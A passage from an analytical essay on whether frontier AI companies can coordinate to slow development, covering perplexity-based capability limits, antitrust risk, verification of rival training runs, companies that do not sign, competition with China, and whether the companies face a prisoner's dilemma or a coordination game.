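OpenAI made its own proposal hours after Amodei's essay appeared. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and people became more capable.

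To set a limit, companies need something to measure, and Pachocki (2026) suggested perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next piece of a text, which it learns to do during pretraining. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it one in six has a perplexity of 6. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Companies could agree, for example, not to train a model with a perplexity below 6 until they could monitor such models reliably.

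Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss as a limit. Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In that later stage of training, a model improves by earning rewards for good results, which doesn't affect the loss measured in pretraining. A company that reached the limit could therefore stop pretraining and move its chips to reinforcement learning.

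Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, newer ones scored higher on an index of capability, and their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (margin of error 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It might achieve less, because companies would put more effort into methods it didn't cover. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply neatly in that situation.

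A limit on compute has a similar weakness, since companies keep finding ways to build better models with the same number of chips. An employee of METR quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, but is not sure it is the right measure. A workable limit would probably need to combine several measures, and Pachocki's proposal allows for that.

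### Antitrust law

An agreement to slow down might be illegal under the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

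A safety argument might not protect an agreement to slow down in court. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe, but few company lawyers would want to go through years of litigation to test this.

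The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute, but nothing binds a company to its decision. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, the companies have a better defence than they would under a formal agreement with each other, which carries the most legal risk. Felstead mainly argues that the features that would make a pause effective, such as inspections and consequences for cheating, also prove that the companies have an agreement. Pachocki's version, in which each company individually adopts common limits, should be legally safer but easier to abandon.

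The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on when they would weigh the benefits of a joint pause instead of condemning it outright. They have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. But new guidance would not bind state attorneys general, and private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses. A law requiring companies to stop at specified levels of capability would solve most of the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring by doing so. Felstead sees no sign that Congress will pass one soon.

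The legal risk may also discourage milder cooperation, such as joint safety testing and information sharing (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Gan notes that the regular meetings planned under the Accord could raise antitrust concerns, even though the Accord's commitments concern safety rather than speed.

Antitrust law can explain why the companies have no agreement on how fast to develop AI, but a company can legally slow down by itself, so the law can't explain why one wouldn't. Critics who suspect a cartel would rather keep the law as it is.

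### Checking what rivals are doing

Companies that agreed to slow down would need to know that the others had done so. Countries took decades to build inspection systems for nuclear weapons, and Anthropic wrote in June that "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". It added that whoever kept going in secret could take the lead. The chips that train a model can also serve customers, so a busy data centre doesn't prove that a company is training one. Goldstein writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that a pause would be impossible to enforce without monitoring the supply of chips and how companies use them.

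Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, so they could notice a large training run before anything went on sale. Evaluators at Anthropic could reassure its rivals, but Anthropic would learn nothing about OpenAI or Google until they admitted evaluators too. Fortune (2026) reports that AI companies want neutral, government-backed checks that hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

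Detection also has to lead to a penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, a penalty of just over 2 was enough to make a company keep its promise. If evaluators caught only one secret training run in four, the penalty would have to exceed 8. Evaluators who can only report what they find have to rely on customers, governments or rival companies to impose the penalty. Fudenberg and Koh found that when trust is only moderate, faster detection can make restraint harder.

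Models that companies use only internally are an even harder problem for such an agreement. Suppose two companies sell equally good models, but one has an internal model three months ahead of what it sells. If both paused, the other company would be three months behind without knowing it. A company that suspects its rival has such a model has a reason to refuse to pause.

Publishing measurements from pretraining reduces the uncertainty. OpenAI has published the trend in its loss since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic has now published its own. Outsiders still have to trust the companies' figures, and a company can leave out its newest model. Pachocki also acknowledged that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, so the company with the largest hidden lead has the most reason not to publish.

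### Companies that don't sign

If only some companies slow down, the others catch up. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, both signed the employees' statement in July, but neither company is among the six that signed the Accord.

A law could bind every developer in the country, including those that don't want to slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be best to start with domestic rules on when companies may develop AI above a specified capability level. Amodei now wants federal law to require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, to set a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement, and to pace the frontier. States could go further in most areas. This is a considerable change from June, when his *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for mandatory tests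 and a government power to block the release of dangerous models. That power would not stop a company from building a stronger model and using it internally.

Amodei's June proposal applied only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a company could match today's frontier in three years with an eighth of the compute, which might put it below the threshold. A lower threshold would cover that company, but it would also burden many developers who are far from the frontier, as critics of regulation fear. Laws also take time, and Amodei himself complains that AI can change beyond recognition in the years Congress may need to act.

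### China as a reason to keep going

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Anthropic argues in an essay about the US and China in 2028 that democracies must lead in AI, and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage in compute. In November, Amodei said one of his reasons for not stopping altogether was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

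By Amodei's own figures, American companies have little room to slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the lead is nine months and Chinese developers keep up their pace. If American companies stopped, they would lose the lead in nine months. If they went at half speed, they would lose it in 18 months, having made nine months' worth of progress. Either way, they would gain nine months for safety work, less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

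American companies could gain more time if Chinese developers keep up mainly by copying their models. Restrictions on chip exports to China might also lengthen the American lead, but they could make the Chinese government less willing to discuss a common limit.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would continue as slowly as they could without losing. The plan depends heavily on how China responds to the pause. Goldstein expects China to stay out, and suspects its interest in safeguards is mostly a way to weaken the American lead.

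Competition from China is a better reason to limit a slowdown than to refuse one. A company nine months ahead of its Chinese rivals could delay a model by six weeks and still be more than seven months ahead. The American company just behind it is a more immediate threat to its lead.

### A dilemma, a coordination problem or just talk

The steps that companies have taken differ in an important way from those they have only proposed:

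| Step | Who | Waits for rivals or government | Limits speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Anthropic | No | No |
| **Controls and audits under the Accord** | Six companies | No | No |
| **Publishing loss figures** | OpenAI, then Anthropic | No | No |
| **Six-week delay** | Anthropic | No | Once |
| **14-day wait** | Anthropic | No | Slightly |
| **Limits on capability** | Proposed by OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
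| **Speed limit in law** | Proposed by Amodei | Yes | Yes |

The best evidence for a prisoner's dilemma is that companies have acted without waiting for others mainly where doing so hardly slows them down. Amodei is also asking for laws, which a company in a prisoner's dilemma needs. OpenAI wants limits too, but still considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". On this reading, the six-week delay is an exception that was short enough for Anthropic to accept.

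A coordination game explains other parts of the record better. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures even though they helped competitors, and Kaplan responded "in kind" within two weeks. Schulman wrote that he signed the July statement because it helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, and such knowledge is valuable in a coordination game. Antitrust law could be keeping them from going further. But a company gives up much less by publishing a graph than by delaying a model for a year, so an exchange of graphs shows only that companies will reciprocate when they give up little by doing so.

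The strongest reason to think the statements were just talk is that most of them required no sacrifice. An executive who expects at least one competitor to keep going can safely offer to slow down if everyone else does. Anthropic published its June report the same week it confidentially filed to go public, and Karpf points out that Amodei called for pacing in September while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A reputation for caution may also appeal to customers, regulators and employees.

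That explanation became less convincing in late November. A company that wanted only goodwill had no need to delay training its next model, though better protection against theft also has commercial value. OpenAI's decision to give its rivals useful data also went beyond talk. The companies' behaviour on speed still fits a prisoner's dilemma best, but their behaviour on sharing information has begun to look like a coordination game.

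Anthropic's delay is a small test of whether AI companies are in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, a rival would have some reason to delay its own next model if it believed Anthropic had really stopped and might stay stopped, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would use the six weeks to catch up. When Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December, the other companies had known about the delay for only four days.
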